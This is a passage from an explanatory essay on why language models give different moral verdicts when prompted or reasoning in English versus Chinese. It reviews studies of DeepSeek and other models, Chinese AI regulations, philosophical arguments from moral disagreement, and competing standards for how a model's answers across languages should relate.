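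Translation could explain much of the input effect. The researchers told the translating models to adapt the posts to the new culture where appropriate. YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and a text message became a link sent on WeChat. A reader of the Chinese version could reasonably assume that the family lives in China and that its members expect different things of each other, so a different verdict would be a response to different facts. Translation can't explain the reasoning effect, because the text of the case stays the same when only the reasoning language changes.

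The experiment used only two languages, so it also can't show that Chinese is special. Models might be more lenient whenever they reason in a language other than English, just as people are more willing to push the man off the footbridge in any language they learned late. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Repeating the experiment in French and Arabic would help, especially if the instruction didn't assign the model a character.

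### Lenient compared with whom

Nearly all the models assigned blame less often than the human baseline. On average they blamed about 40% of the Reddit posters, whereas Reddit users had blamed 54%. On the Chinese cases the models averaged 30%, against a baseline of 50%. Li and colleagues call this a leniency bias, but neither baseline represents English or Chinese speakers in general. Reddit users who comment on strangers' quarrels may enjoy assigning blame. The Chinese baseline comes from the annotations of the original multiple-choice questions, so it may depend more on how people wrote and selected the questions than on how often Chinese speakers blame each other.

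A matching blame rate also wouldn't prove agreement. A model could blame exactly half the posters and pick the wrong half.

The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning in Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese opinion. Testing that would require Chinese and English speakers to judge the same posts.

### DeepSeek on bribes, protests and friends

A developer might also restrict what a model says about some subjects in one language. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, looked for signs of this by comparing DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, with four American ones: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The models rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 5.

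In the institutional cases, the answer may depend on how well the authorities or an employer function. In one, a driver bribes a police officer who has falsely accused him of a traffic offence. In another, citizens hold a peaceful demonstration that the government has declared illegal. Others involve reporting an employer's fraud, hiring a relative or hiding income from the tax office. The interpersonal cases involve no authorities. In one, someone pretends to be ill because they don't feel like going to a friend's celebration.

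These are the average ratings from the first of two studies:

| Cases | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Chinese | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Institutional, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Interpersonal, in Chinese | 2.12 | 1.79 |

DeepSeek was stricter than the American models about the institutional cases in both languages, but the gap was about twice as wide in Chinese (0.48 points compared with 0.23). It was more permissive about the interpersonal cases. The second study added versions of the institutional cases that left it unclear whether official channels would work. DeepSeek was again stricter in Chinese, where a random rating from an American model would be higher than one from DeepSeek about 58% of the time, compared with 52% in English (counting ties as half). The difference on the interpersonal cases was no longer significant.

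Powdthavee suggests that content moderation explains the pattern, citing research by Pan and Xu on political censorship in Chinese models. Moderation would explain a gap that is wider in Chinese and concentrated in cases about government. But neither study tested this explanation, and several results fit it poorly.

Moderation usually leads a model to refuse or change the subject, whereas DeepSeek gave low ratings. It did refuse some of the institutional cases in Chinese, but so did GPT-4o, which Chinese regulators don't control. The averages exclude refusals. The comparison also combines politically sensitive acts with acts that aren't sensitive. A censor has much more reason to discourage sympathy for an illegal demonstration than for a manager who hires a cousin, so if censorship is responsible, the gap should be widest for the demonstration and for online criticism of the government,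 and narrow for the hiring. If it is equally wide for bribery, a simpler explanation is that the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data strongly condemns corruption.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test treats DeepSeek's 600 Chinese ratings in the second study as independent when they are repeated answers to 30 cases. And a single Chinese model can't show what Chinese models have in common. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a related model, DeepSeek-R1, was more lenient when everything was in Chinese, even on cases that were mostly about workplaces and public rules. The questions and cases were different, but the contrast makes it risky to say that DeepSeek is generally stricter in Chinese.

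DeepSeek V3's weights are public, so a researcher could fairly easily put the same cases to a privately run copy and to the company's own service. If a filter on the service causes the gap between the English and Chinese verdicts, the copy won't show it. If the copy shows the same gap, it comes from training.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law gives developers a reason to restrict some answers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require content to uphold the twelve "core socialist values", which include *wenming*, or civility. They also prohibit several categories of content, including content that incites people to subvert state power or that undermines national unity.

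The 2023 measures could plausibly affect how a model judges the illegal demonstration. They could also have influenced the Chinese answer about the deleted threads, which mentioned the need for "a clean cyberspace", a phrase that resembles official language. Their implications for a driver who pays a corrupt policeman, or a woman who reveals her brother's secret, are much less clear.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever language the user writes in, so they don't by themselves explain why DeepSeek's gap was wider in Chinese. The rules don't require a company to check Chinese answers more carefully. It might do so because most of its mainland users write in Chinese, but that is a guess.

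### Training data

An intuitive explanation is that a model learns English speakers' morals from English text and Chinese speakers' morals from Chinese text. This is hard to test, partly because few developers publish the share of each language in their training data. Among those that do, the shares vary widely. Meta reported that multilingual text made up about 8% of Llama 3's training data, and only part of that was Chinese. DeepSeek reported that V2's training data contained about 12% more Chinese than English.

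If the amount of Chinese text matters, we might expect models from Chinese companies to change more between the languages. The blame rates that Li and colleagues published allow a rough check. On the Reddit cases, the five Chinese models were on average 12 points more lenient when everything was in Chinese, and the eight American and European models were 2 points more lenient. On the Chinese cases, the two groups were 7 and 2 points more lenient. This fits the explanation, but with only 13 models the difference could be due to chance, and one of the Chinese models, GLM-4.6, became stricter on the Reddit cases. Chinese companies may also tune and filter their models differently, so the amount of Chinese text may not be the cause.

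More specifically, Powdthavee's main hypothesis was that people who live with corrupt officials and unreliable courts may write about bribery more forgivingly, and that a model trained on their writing may pick this up. If so, verdicts should differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions. To test this, Powdthavee gave six models the cases in nine languages and scored each language community on corruption, the rule of law and press freedom.

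In the first study, the language of the prompt explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings, and the predicted relationship was not statistically significant. In the second, when the cases left it unclear how well the institutions worked, the correlation between institutional distance and moral difference was only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. It rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing that it did not fit the pattern. Powdthavee describes this higher correlation as something for a new study to confirm. The result that includes Chinese is the relevant one for comparing English and Chinese.

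Denmark and China were the furthest apart on the institutional scores, but the models gave nearly the same verdicts in Danish and Chinese. Powdthavee's explanation draws on a finding by Haslett and others that models' answers to moral questions in Mandarin are closer to Western opinion than to Chinese opinion, even when the models were made in China. If this explanation is right, what a model learns from English text, or from later training to give preferred answers, may outweigh most of what it learns from Chinese text.

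Content moderation is a less convincing explanation for the other result that doesn't fit, the large difference between Chinese and Hindi despite their similar institutional scores. Powdthavee argues in one passage that moderation increased this difference by bringing DeepSeek's Chinese ratings into line with its Hindi ones, but that would have reduced the difference. DeepSeek was also only one of the six models averaged.

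None of these studies changed the training data, so they can't separate the data's influence from the developer's. An experimenter could separate them by training two copies of a small model in the same way, except that one gets much more Chinese text. If that copy learns Chinese speakers' values from the extra text, its verdicts in Chinese should move towards those of Chinese speakers, including on cases where Chinese and English speakers disagree. If it only learns to read Chinese better, it should make fewer mistakes about what happened in each case, and its Chinese verdicts should move closer to its English ones.

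## What moral disagreement does and does not show

A survey can show that most people in one country approve of an act and most people in another do not. Some philosophers conclude from such disagreements that moral questions have no single correct answer. Others conclude only that people should be less sure of their own answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus inferred from people's disagreements about what is good or bad that nothing is good or bad by nature. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism* mentions that some readers find a kind of relativism in the ancient Chinese Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi.

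Applied to English and Chinese speakers, the argument has three premises:

1. The two groups judge the same act differently.
2. They would still do so if everyone knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and was impartial.
3. If a disagreement would persist under those conditions, no single answer is correct, or at least confidence in any answer should fall.

The argument is usually directed against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and that careful inquiry can discover which ones. A realist can dispute any of the argument's three steps.

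### Do the two groups contradict each other?

The first premise requires one group to assert what the other denies, but groups can give different answers without contradicting each other. A student in Beijing who calls spitting *bu daode* and a student in Vancouver who calls it wrong but not immoral both condemn it. Two societies may also judge a practice differently because their circumstances differ, and the encyclopedia gives polygamy as an example. If each society is judging polygamy only under its own conditions, both judgements can be true, and both may follow from a principle the societies share.

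People who use a word differently can still disagree, though. The philosopher Richard Hare imagined communities that apply "good" to very different people and acts, by different criteria, but all use it to commend. When their members argue over whether somebody is good, they still seem to disagree. The same may hold for "immoral" and *bu daode*. If people use both words to discourage an act and criticise whoever does it, then two people who apply them differently may want each other to behave differently, and a better translation won't reconcile them.

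Differences in the strength of a judgement are harder to classify. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant convicted of manslaughter for killing a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but the two regions responded alike to a version in which the applicant had stolen a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes the experiment and treats the result as a moral disagreement about when violence is justified. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser reply that northerners and southerners may both disapprove of the violence, only to different degrees. The same doubt applies to many of the gaps between English and Chinese speakers, because they are differences between average ratings.

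The premise also refers to groups, but surveys usually find a difference in percentages. In Tännsjö and Ahlenius's figures for the switch, 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese participants were in favour. Leaving aside the mismatch in wording, an American and a Chinese participant picked at random would give opposite answers about 49% of the time (0.81 × 0.48 + 0.19 × 0.52). Two Chinese participants would do so about 50% of the time, and two Americans about 31%. So if disagreement about the switch casts doubt on whether there is a correct answer, disagreement within China already does so, and adding the Americans hardly strengthens the doubt.

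### The magistrate and the mob

The second premise is about what people would think under better conditions, which nobody can observe directly. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that researchers can still test the premise by looking for disagreements that ignorance, bad reasoning and bias don't explain. One of their examples is a study comparing Chinese and American students, which Fitzpatrick (2014) describes in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* and cites as unpublished data from Peng and others.

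The participants were Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent. They read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. If the authorities don't punish someone immediately, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, but they can prevent the riot by framing an innocent man, and they decide to do so. The researchers asked whether this was the right thing to do.

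The American students tended to say that it was not, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was, and that the townspeople were the ones responsible for the innocent man's punishment. Fitzpatrick gives no percentages or sample sizes, so the difference could be modest, or the two groups could be nearly unanimous on opposite sides.

The direction of this difference is surprising given the trolley studies, in which Chinese participants were usually less willing than Americans to endorse sacrificing one person for several. If both results are sound, the groups can't differ only in how much weight they give to the number of lives. One possible explanation is that the magistrate case involves officials, whose job is to keep order, while a bystander at a railway switch has no such role. Some of the Chinese students in Leicester refused to divert the train because they thought they had no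 right to decide. A version in which a private citizen frames the innocent man would test this explanation.

### Would better information end the disagreement?

The researchers also asked both groups factual questions about the case, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain and suffering. Their answers did not differ significantly. Doris and Plakias conclude that different beliefs about the facts don't readily explain the different verdicts. They also see no reason to call either group irrational, and they regard both as impartial because the case is hypothetical.

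The two factual questions that Fitzpatrick mentions leave out other things a participant might consider, such as whether the framing will stay secret, whether its discovery would cause a worse riot or make people stop trusting the courts, and whether the real murderer will kill again. Someone who expects the plan to fail can oppose it for the sake of the people it is meant to save. In the story, framing the man would prevent the rioting, but readers don't always believe this, and Chinese and American students may have different experience of what officials can keep quiet. The samples may also have been too small to reveal a difference. A better study would ask each participant how likely these outcomes are and compare Chinese and American students who gave the same estimates.

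The philosopher Richard Brandt made a more thorough check in the 1950s, when he studied the Hopi, a Native American people. He found that Hopi children kept birds on strings as pets and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom survived long, and that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but his informants did not think that animals are insensitive to pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference in attitude. Michele Moody-Adams objects that acts and institutions have meanings peculiar to each culture, so an outsider can't be certain that both sides are judging the same thing. *Moral Psychology* considers this too pessimistic, and points out that if she is right, realists can't use such evidence to show underlying agreement either.

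A realist might also deny that the students were impartial. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that answers to the magistrate case show partiality, which ideal judges would not have. Even in a hypothetical case, a reader can identify with the officials, the frightened residents or the framed man, and students in one country may identify with one of these more readily than students in the other. Researchers could test for partiality by telling some participants that the framed man belongs to their own ethnic group and others that he does not.

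Fitzpatrick himself replies that the students probably hadn't thought about the case for long. He draws on research suggesting that most moral judgements are quick, automatic reactions. People sometimes strongly condemn an act, such as consensual incest between siblings, but can't state any principle that explains why. Many realists hold that moral inquiry requires a person to go further, comparing her reactions to particular cases with her general principles and revising whichever seem less secure until they fit together, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. An American student who rejects the framing might ask herself why she accepts military action that will predictably kill innocent people. A Chinese student who approves of it might ask whether he would accept a system in which officials could frame anyone. Both might change their minds, or become surer of what they already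 thought.

This reply is weak because it can explain away nearly any evidence. If two people still disagree after a year of reflection, a realist can say that they needed more time. Fitzpatrick acknowledges that the ideal conditions are hard to define. If no human being could meet them, the claim that people would agree under them is very hard to test. If they are modest, some disagreements would fairly obviously survive. The philosopher Brian Leiter therefore looks to professional ethicists, who still disagree about what makes an act right after years of reflection and despite knowing each other's arguments. Derek Parfit thought it too early to draw conclusions even from their disagreement, because people have pursued ethics free of religious influence for only a short time.

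Fitzpatrick also argues that the two groups may share their basic values. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople for what happened to the innocent man, which suggests that they thought something bad had happened to him. Perhaps both groups value individual liberty and a peaceful community and disagree only about how to weigh one against the other. Fitzpatrick thinks that disagreements of this sort may be less of a problem for realists. The dissertation *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) argues that appealing to shared values fails as a defence of realism. The appeal does leave open the most important question, which is whether the authorities should frame the man. If realists think there is a correct answer, they still have to explain why people would come to agree on it.

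So the second premise is unproven for English and Chinese speakers. The magistrate study is some evidence for it, but the study is unpublished and compares students on a single case.

### Mackie's argument from ways of life

Suppose some of the disagreement would persist. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral disagreement counts against objective moral values, and most later work on the third premise starts from his discussion.

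Mackie did not claim that disagreement alone shows that there is no truth. Scientists also disagree, but he thought they do so because they have to speculate from inadequate evidence. He thought moral codes vary because people live differently. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Views about filial piety could be explained similarly. Where old people depend on their children for food and care, children grow up seeing their parents support their grandparents, and come to believe that a good person does this. Mackie found this kind of explanation more plausible than the idea that all societies perceive the same objective values but most perceive them very badly.

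Mackie's explanation can be true even if there are moral facts. People may approve of looking after their parents because they grew up with the practice, and they may also have a duty to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the explanation shows only that we can account for the variation without assuming that there are moral facts. This removes one possible source of support for moral realism but doesn't refute it.

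Moral disagreement is direct evidence against realism only if we add an assumption about how people discover moral facts. David Wiggins proposed that if something is true, people will come to agree on it under favourable circumstances. If that holds for ethics, disagreement that persists under favourable circumstances is evidence against realism. But a realist can make the weaker assumption that people in such circumstances can come to know some moral truths, while others are too difficult to know, and some realists don't expect agreement at all.

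Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, defines realism as requiring only that some moral truths are objective. A realist could therefore concede that the magistrate case has no correct answer and still maintain that torturing someone for fun is wrong everywhere. As opponents of realism, Machery, Kelly and Stich (2005) defend a similar position in *Moral Realism and Cross-Cultural Normative Diversity*. Responding to different cross-cultural findings, they argue for what they call a moderate anti-realism, on which there is no fact of the matter about some moral issues. Someone could consistently hold both views, and the dispute would then be about how many issues have no correct answer, and which ones.

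Concluding that no answer is correct raises another problem. Philosophers disagree persistently about free will, the nature of numbers and whether moral realism is true. If persistent disagreement shows that a question has no correct answer, then the question of realism has none either, and opponents of realism can't claim to have answered it correctly. Mackie's followers can reply that moral disagreement has a special cause, such as differing ways of life, that disagreement about numbers lacks. But then their case depends mostly on the claim about causes, and only a little on the fact that English and Chinese speakers give different answers.

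### Several true moralities

David Wong, a philosopher who writes on Chinese and Western ethics, offers an alternative to both Mackie and the realists. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that there is no single true morality, but that some moralities are better than others. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes him as one of the few philosophers who openly defend a form of moral relativism.

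According to New Books Network's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong sees moralities as products of human culture that help people cooperate and help each person's motives fit together. People everywhere have certain needs and tendencies, so not every set of rules could do this. A code that let people break any promise they regretted would not sustain cooperation for long. But these limits leave room for more than one adequate morality. Wong compares traditions that put relationships and community first with traditions that put individual autonomy and rights first. Each may meet the requirements, and in his view no further fact makes only one of them true. He argues that this is part of the best explanation of the hardest moral disagreements.

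The *Analects* discusses a son whose father has stolen a sheep. A community that relies on strong families to raise children, care for the sick and settle quarrels could expect the son to keep quiet, while one that relies on impartial courts could expect him to testify. If both arrangements work and suit human nature well enough, a relativist like Wong can say that the son ought to keep quiet by the standards of one adequate morality and ought to testify by the standards of another.

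The main objection to this view is that it implies the two speakers don't really disagree. If "he ought to keep quiet" means roughly that one morality requires it, and "he ought to testify" means that another does, then both speakers may be right, just as one person can truly say "it's raining" in Shanghai while another truly says "it isn't" in London. But people who argue about the son seem to contradict each other, so the view seems to be wrong about what they mean. The British philosopher G. E. Moore raised an early form of this objection against the view that moral claims merely report the speaker's attitudes.

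Wong and others answer that people can disagree without having beliefs that contradict each other. If one speaker wants a son to protect his father and the other wants him to tell the court, they can't both get their way. This explains why the two keep arguing, but it also weakens the link between their argument and the truth of what they say, since each could accept that the other's claim is true and still oppose him. Some relativists instead hold that both speakers are talking about the same claim, but that its truth depends on the standards of the person assessing it. Anyone who assesses the dispute will then find at most one of them right. Wong's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* has a section on when people who differ in their moral beliefs actually disagree.

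The limits raise a second difficulty. Some very unjust societies have been stable and have got millions of people to cooperate. If stability and cooperation are enough to make a morality adequate, a relativist may have to accept one that permits slavery. The relativist could reply that slaves obey under threat, which isn't cooperation in the relevant sense. But the more fairness the relativist builds into the idea of cooperation, the more the theory depends on a value that is supposed to hold for everyone.

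Even if Wong is right, we can't learn from a survey what is true within a morality. People who share a morality can still contradict each other about what it requires, as the Chinese participants may have done over the switch. A majority may also misapply its own standards, for example by getting the facts wrong. A woman who grew up with both traditions can't find out what she owes her father by asking which group she belongs to.

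### Whether another person's view is evidence

The weaker form of the third premise is about confidence, not moral truth. Suppose two clerks who are equally careful and have made equally few mistakes count the same pile of ballots. One gets 412 and the other gets 421. Neither has any reason to think the other is the one who miscounted, so both should be less sure of their count until they have counted again.

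Philosophers call two people *peers* on a question if they have equally good evidence and reason about it equally well. *Conciliationism* is the view that you should give up a belief, or hold it less confidently, when you find that a peer disagrees. Sarah McGrath applied a similar principle to ethics in 2008. She argued that your belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. In her view, many beliefs about contested subjects such as capital punishment and eating meat therefore aren't knowledge.

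How much a disagreement should lower your confidence depends on how reliable the other person is. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is correct. You get such questions right 80% of the time, and so does someone else who works independently. If the two of you disagree, the chance that you are right falls from 80% to 50%. If the other person is right only 60% of the time, it falls only to (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%.

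This argument doesn't depend on ideal conditions, because two people can be equally well placed to judge even if both could be better informed. It therefore avoids the difficulties with the second premise. It implies only that people should be less confident now, and leaves open whether they could find the answer later.

The argument is harder to apply to whole populations, because their members don't form their opinions independently. If a million people learned a rule from the same textbooks, their agreement may be little better evidence for the rule than the opinion of whoever wrote the textbooks. This applies equally to English and Chinese speakers.

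Groups can also differ in how widely they share a moral view while their majorities agree, and this is easy to mistake for a conflict. In Tännsjö and Ahlenius's survey, the majority in both countries favoured flipping the switch, though only barely in China, and the majority in both opposed pushing the man. For someone who counted both populations' opinions as evidence, the Chinese answers would be a reason to be less confident in the majority view about the switch and more confident in the majority view about pushing the man.

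The magistrate case seems to be a real conflict, and it shows how hard it is to decide who is a peer. We can judge ballot clerks by their past mistakes, but we have no agreed list of correct moral answers to check people against. If an American dismisses anybody who approves of framing an innocent man as a poor judge of right and wrong, she assumes the answer to the question in dispute, and a Chinese student could dismiss her in the same way. If she instead considers only the students' knowledge, care and fair-mindedness, she has no obvious reason to rank one group above the other. She may reasonably think that neither group is well placed to judge, since the students had only read a short story about a riot and are not experts on justice. In that case she should give the American answers, which happen to agree with hers, as little weight as the Chinese ones.

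Critics of conciliationism, who hold that it can be reasonable to stand firm, point out that philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about conciliationism itself. So its supporters should apparently become less confident in it. This makes conciliationism awkward to rely on, but doesn't show that it is false.

The argument also doesn't apply to many moral beliefs. Nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad and that parents are responsible for looking after their children, and McGrath doesn't count an isolated dissenter as a peer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some studies have found clear majorities even on several debated issues in applied ethics, which would narrow the argument further. The argument is strongest where thoughtful English and Chinese speakers have considered the same case and still disagree.

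The reasons behind an opposing answer can matter more than the number of people who give it. The Chinese students held the rioters responsible for the innocent man's punishment. An American who had thought only about the authorities may not have asked how much the people who threatened to riot were to blame. Once she has considered this, she may accept or reject the students' reason, and her opinion will depend on that reason rather than on how many people gave it.

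Disagreement between cultures raises one further doubt more sharply than disagreement between neighbours does. An American who condemns the framing might have approved of it if she had grown up in China. Some philosophers think that a belief is knowledge only if the same method couldn't easily have led the person to a false one. On this view, if she absorbed her belief from the people around her, she doesn't know that the framing is wrong, even if it is, because the same method could easily have given her the opposite answer.

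How serious this is depends on what counts as the same method, which the argument's defenders find hard to define. A person who has looked for the strongest reasons on the other side, and has sometimes changed her mind as a result, is no longer just repeating what she absorbed as a child. Her upbringing probably still affects which reasons she finds strong. But the doubt is greater for a verdict she has never examined, and the quick answers students give about a short story may often be unexamined.

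## Which standard a model's English and Chinese answers should meet

People already ask language models for moral advice, so developers can't wait for philosophers to settle the dispute about moral truth. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers need principles for the model's behaviour that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that they don't need to discover the true moral theory first.

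Suppose a woman is offered a three-year job abroad. Her widowed father has had a stroke and needs help every day with cooking and washing, and she is his only child. The new salary would pay for a carer, and he tells her to go. She asks a model in both languages whether it would be wrong to take the job, and it answers no in English and yes in Chinese.

The developer could make the model give the same verdict in both languages, or accept the difference if it reflects what speakers of each language think. The model could also fit its verdict to the woman's situation, or explain how people disagree and leave the verdict to her. Two other users facing the same decision help test these standards: a Singaporean who writes in Chinese and a student from Beijing who writes in English.

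### One verdict in both languages

If the daughter asks the model in both English and Chinese, her father, his stroke and the job are the same each time, so if it gives her opposite verdicts, at least one is bad advice. Even a relativist such as David Wong could agree, because her community and its morality also stay the same. The same reasoning applies to the Singaporean and the Beijing student, who would each get the same answer in either language.

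Li and colleagues worry that users get different verdicts in different languages without knowing it. They also criticise the assumption in safety testing that a model will handle a translated case well if it handles the English version well. But they think consistency is a safety requirement only in some settings, and that local adaptation is needed in others.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes a principle close to this standard. The 2025 version tells the model to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem gets the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The passage is about demographic details and doesn't mention language. But if a student's name shouldn't change a mark, there seems to be no reason for the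 language of a question to change the verdict on the same facts.

A model can be consistent and wrong. For example, a model that condemned every job abroad in both languages would pass a consistency test. A developer might also achieve consistency by training the Chinese answers to agree with the English ones, but the Chinese answers would then take on whatever judgements are most common in English-language text. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods designed for mathematics, which treat reasoning in other languages as a translation of English reasoning. They argue that this fails in ethics because cultures apply different moral frameworks. That is a good reason not to use English as the template, but it doesn't show that one person should get two verdicts. The developer could make the answers agree by changing the English ones instead, or by changing both sets.

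It can also be hard to tell whether two versions of a case state the same facts. Lee and colleagues adapted their cases to each culture because a directly translated story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant carries American assumptions. But an adapted case is about different people in a different country, so a model may have good reason to judge it differently. The standard is easier to defend if it calls for the same verdict on the same facts, and testing it requires a plain translation that states the country.

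A developer who adopts this standard also has to decide how much variation to tolerate. Li and colleagues call a model "coherent" if it changes few verdicts and if the two kinds of language change affect it in similar proportions on both sets of cases. They set the limit for "few" at 21%, the median of their nine models. Roughly half of any group would pass a cutoff set at its own median, even if all the models were erratic. Only DeepSeek-R1 qualified as coherent, and it still changed up to 17% of its verdicts. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrations, and a company advising people about their parents should probably choose a stricter one.

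### The majority view among speakers of the language

A handful of companies now give moral advice to hundreds of millions of people, and it seems arrogant for them to overrule what communities think about family. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) begins from the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Lee and colleagues go further towards local standards, writing that models in areas such as law and healthcare need to reason within the user's linguistic and cultural context and take account of local values.

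Neither claims that the majority is right. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes one way to build local opinion into a model. A model is "distributionally pluralistic" if it gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 60% of Chinese speakers would call the daughter's departure wrong, the model would call it wrong in 60% of its Chinese replies.

Giving answers in the same proportions as people do is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a strange way to give advice, since two daughters in identical situations could get opposite verdicts by chance. Always giving the majority's answer would avoid this, but it would hide the view of the other 40%. A small shift in opinion could also reverse the advice. In Tännsjö and Ahlenius's survey, 52% of the Chinese participants favoured flipping the switch. If 3% of the participants had changed their answer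 from yes to no, a model following the majority would have reversed its verdict for everybody.

Majorities can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues use the Moral Machine answers as the "ground truth" for measuring how well models align with people, but they add that the data describe what people chose and don't prescribe what a system should do. This caution matters because one of their six measures is whether people would rather save someone of high social status, such as an executive, than someone of low status, such as a homeless person. A model with a perfect score would copy any preference that speakers of the language have for saving people of high status.

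Chinese tradition offers a similar caution. In passage 13.24 of the *Analects*, a student asks Confucius about a man whom everyone in his village likes. Confucius says that this isn't enough to judge him by, and that it would be better if the good villagers liked him and the bad ones disliked him.

This standard works worst for the Singaporean and the Beijing student. Lee and colleagues say that they use language as a proxy for culture and that they count every region where people speak a language. Mainland China has about 1.4 billion people and Singapore about six million, so the majority view among Chinese speakers is in practice the mainland view, and it would stay the same even if every Singaporean disagreed. The Beijing student would be told what Americans and Britons think she owes her parents in Beijing.

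The proxy could also mislead the model about the law. Chinese law obliges adult children to support parents who need it, and Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act lets elderly parents who can't support themselves claim money from their children. England has no comparable general duty. If a model assumed the student lived in England because she used English, it would leave out a legal obligation she has.

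Gabriel discusses John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which community she would belong to, or which language she would type in, would have little reason to want the morals she was judged by to depend on her language. She might accept a rule based on her community, but the model would then need to find out which community that was.

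The majority view is the right answer when someone asks what people think. If the daughter asks what her father's neighbours will think of her, she would learn more from a survey of his town than from any argument. The answer should then depend on where the neighbours live, whatever language she asks in.

### A verdict fitted to the person

In passage 11.22 of the *Analects*, two students ask Confucius whether they should act at once on what they have learned. He tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, and tells Ran You to go ahead. When a third student asks why the answers differ, Confucius explains that Ran You tends to hold back and Zilu has more than enough energy for two. He gave the two students opposite advice because their temperaments differed, though they spoke the same language.

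A model could treat the daughter the same way, by asking whether anybody else can look after her father, whether he means it when he tells her to go, how quickly she could get home, and whether she has promised him anything. Passage 4.19 of the *Analects*, which is close to her case, advises against travelling far while one's parents are alive, but adds that anyone who does travel should have a definite destination. Readers often take the second half to permit travel as long as the parents know where to find their child, so a Chinese answer that quoted only the first half would be stricter than the full passage.

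Some researchers who study models defend this standard. Sorensen and his co-authors call a model "steerable" if it can answer from a particular perspective on request. In a follow-up, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng, Sorensen and others pair a general model with smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community, and the general model can draw on whichever one fits. Somebody still has to decide which community fits, and for the Singaporean, the language of her message would be a poor way to decide.

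OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and one of its new examples closely resembles the daughter's case. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must show those assumptions and let the person correct them. If the daughter had once said that she never wanted to live far from her father, the model could remind her and ask whether that was still true. The rule would also protect the Beijing student, who could see and reject any assumption about her background.

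Researchers can test part of this ability with cases like those of Lee and colleagues, in which the right answer is "ambiguous" when the character's stated values conflict. Their training cases have three values on each side of a dilemma, taken from topics in the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. A version for the daughter might say that she puts her father before her career but also promised her late mother not to waste her education. A model that answered "ambiguous" in English and "wrong" in Chinese would fail to follow her values in Chinese.

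Such a test can't show whether the values are good ones, and a model that took every user's commitments as given would simply advise people to follow the values they were raised with. Suppose a brother and sister both grew up believing that sons may emigrate and daughters must stay. The model would tell him to go and her to stay, in any language. Infobae reports that the revised Model Spec has a rule against one form of this. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

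Nearly every moral theory allows circumstances to change the verdict, and a promise counts as a circumstance because it changes the position of the person who made it. Theories disagree about how to treat a moral commitment, such as a woman's belief that children must never leave their parents. On a view like Wong's, her community's morality may help to determine what she ought to do. A realist would say that her belief is either true or false, and that the model should take it seriously without assuming it is true. In many conversations, a model can avoid choosing between these views by explaining what follows if she accepts the duty and why some people reject it.

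Confucian writers on AI don't all favour deferring to the user either. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020), Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and their co-authors draw on Confucian ethics to argue that a robot should sometimes rebuke people who ask it to do wrong, even when this is impolite, because it helps them reflect and develop their character. If the daughter asked for help hiding the job from her father until she had left, a model built on these lines would fit its answer to her by objecting.

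In practice, most people write two sentences and expect a reply. Asking them six questions would be tiresome, but a model that asks none has to guess at what they left out, and is then most likely to treat the language they wrote in as a clue.

### An answer that reports the disagreement

The 2025 Model Spec takes this approach to many moral questions. When somebody asks whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants the model to present laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance. It should give the strongest arguments for each position, with more attention to positions that more people accept and that the evidence supports better. Violations of fundamental human rights are an exception, so the model should say plainly that slavery is wrong. Sorensen and his co-authors call the general approach "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range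 of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

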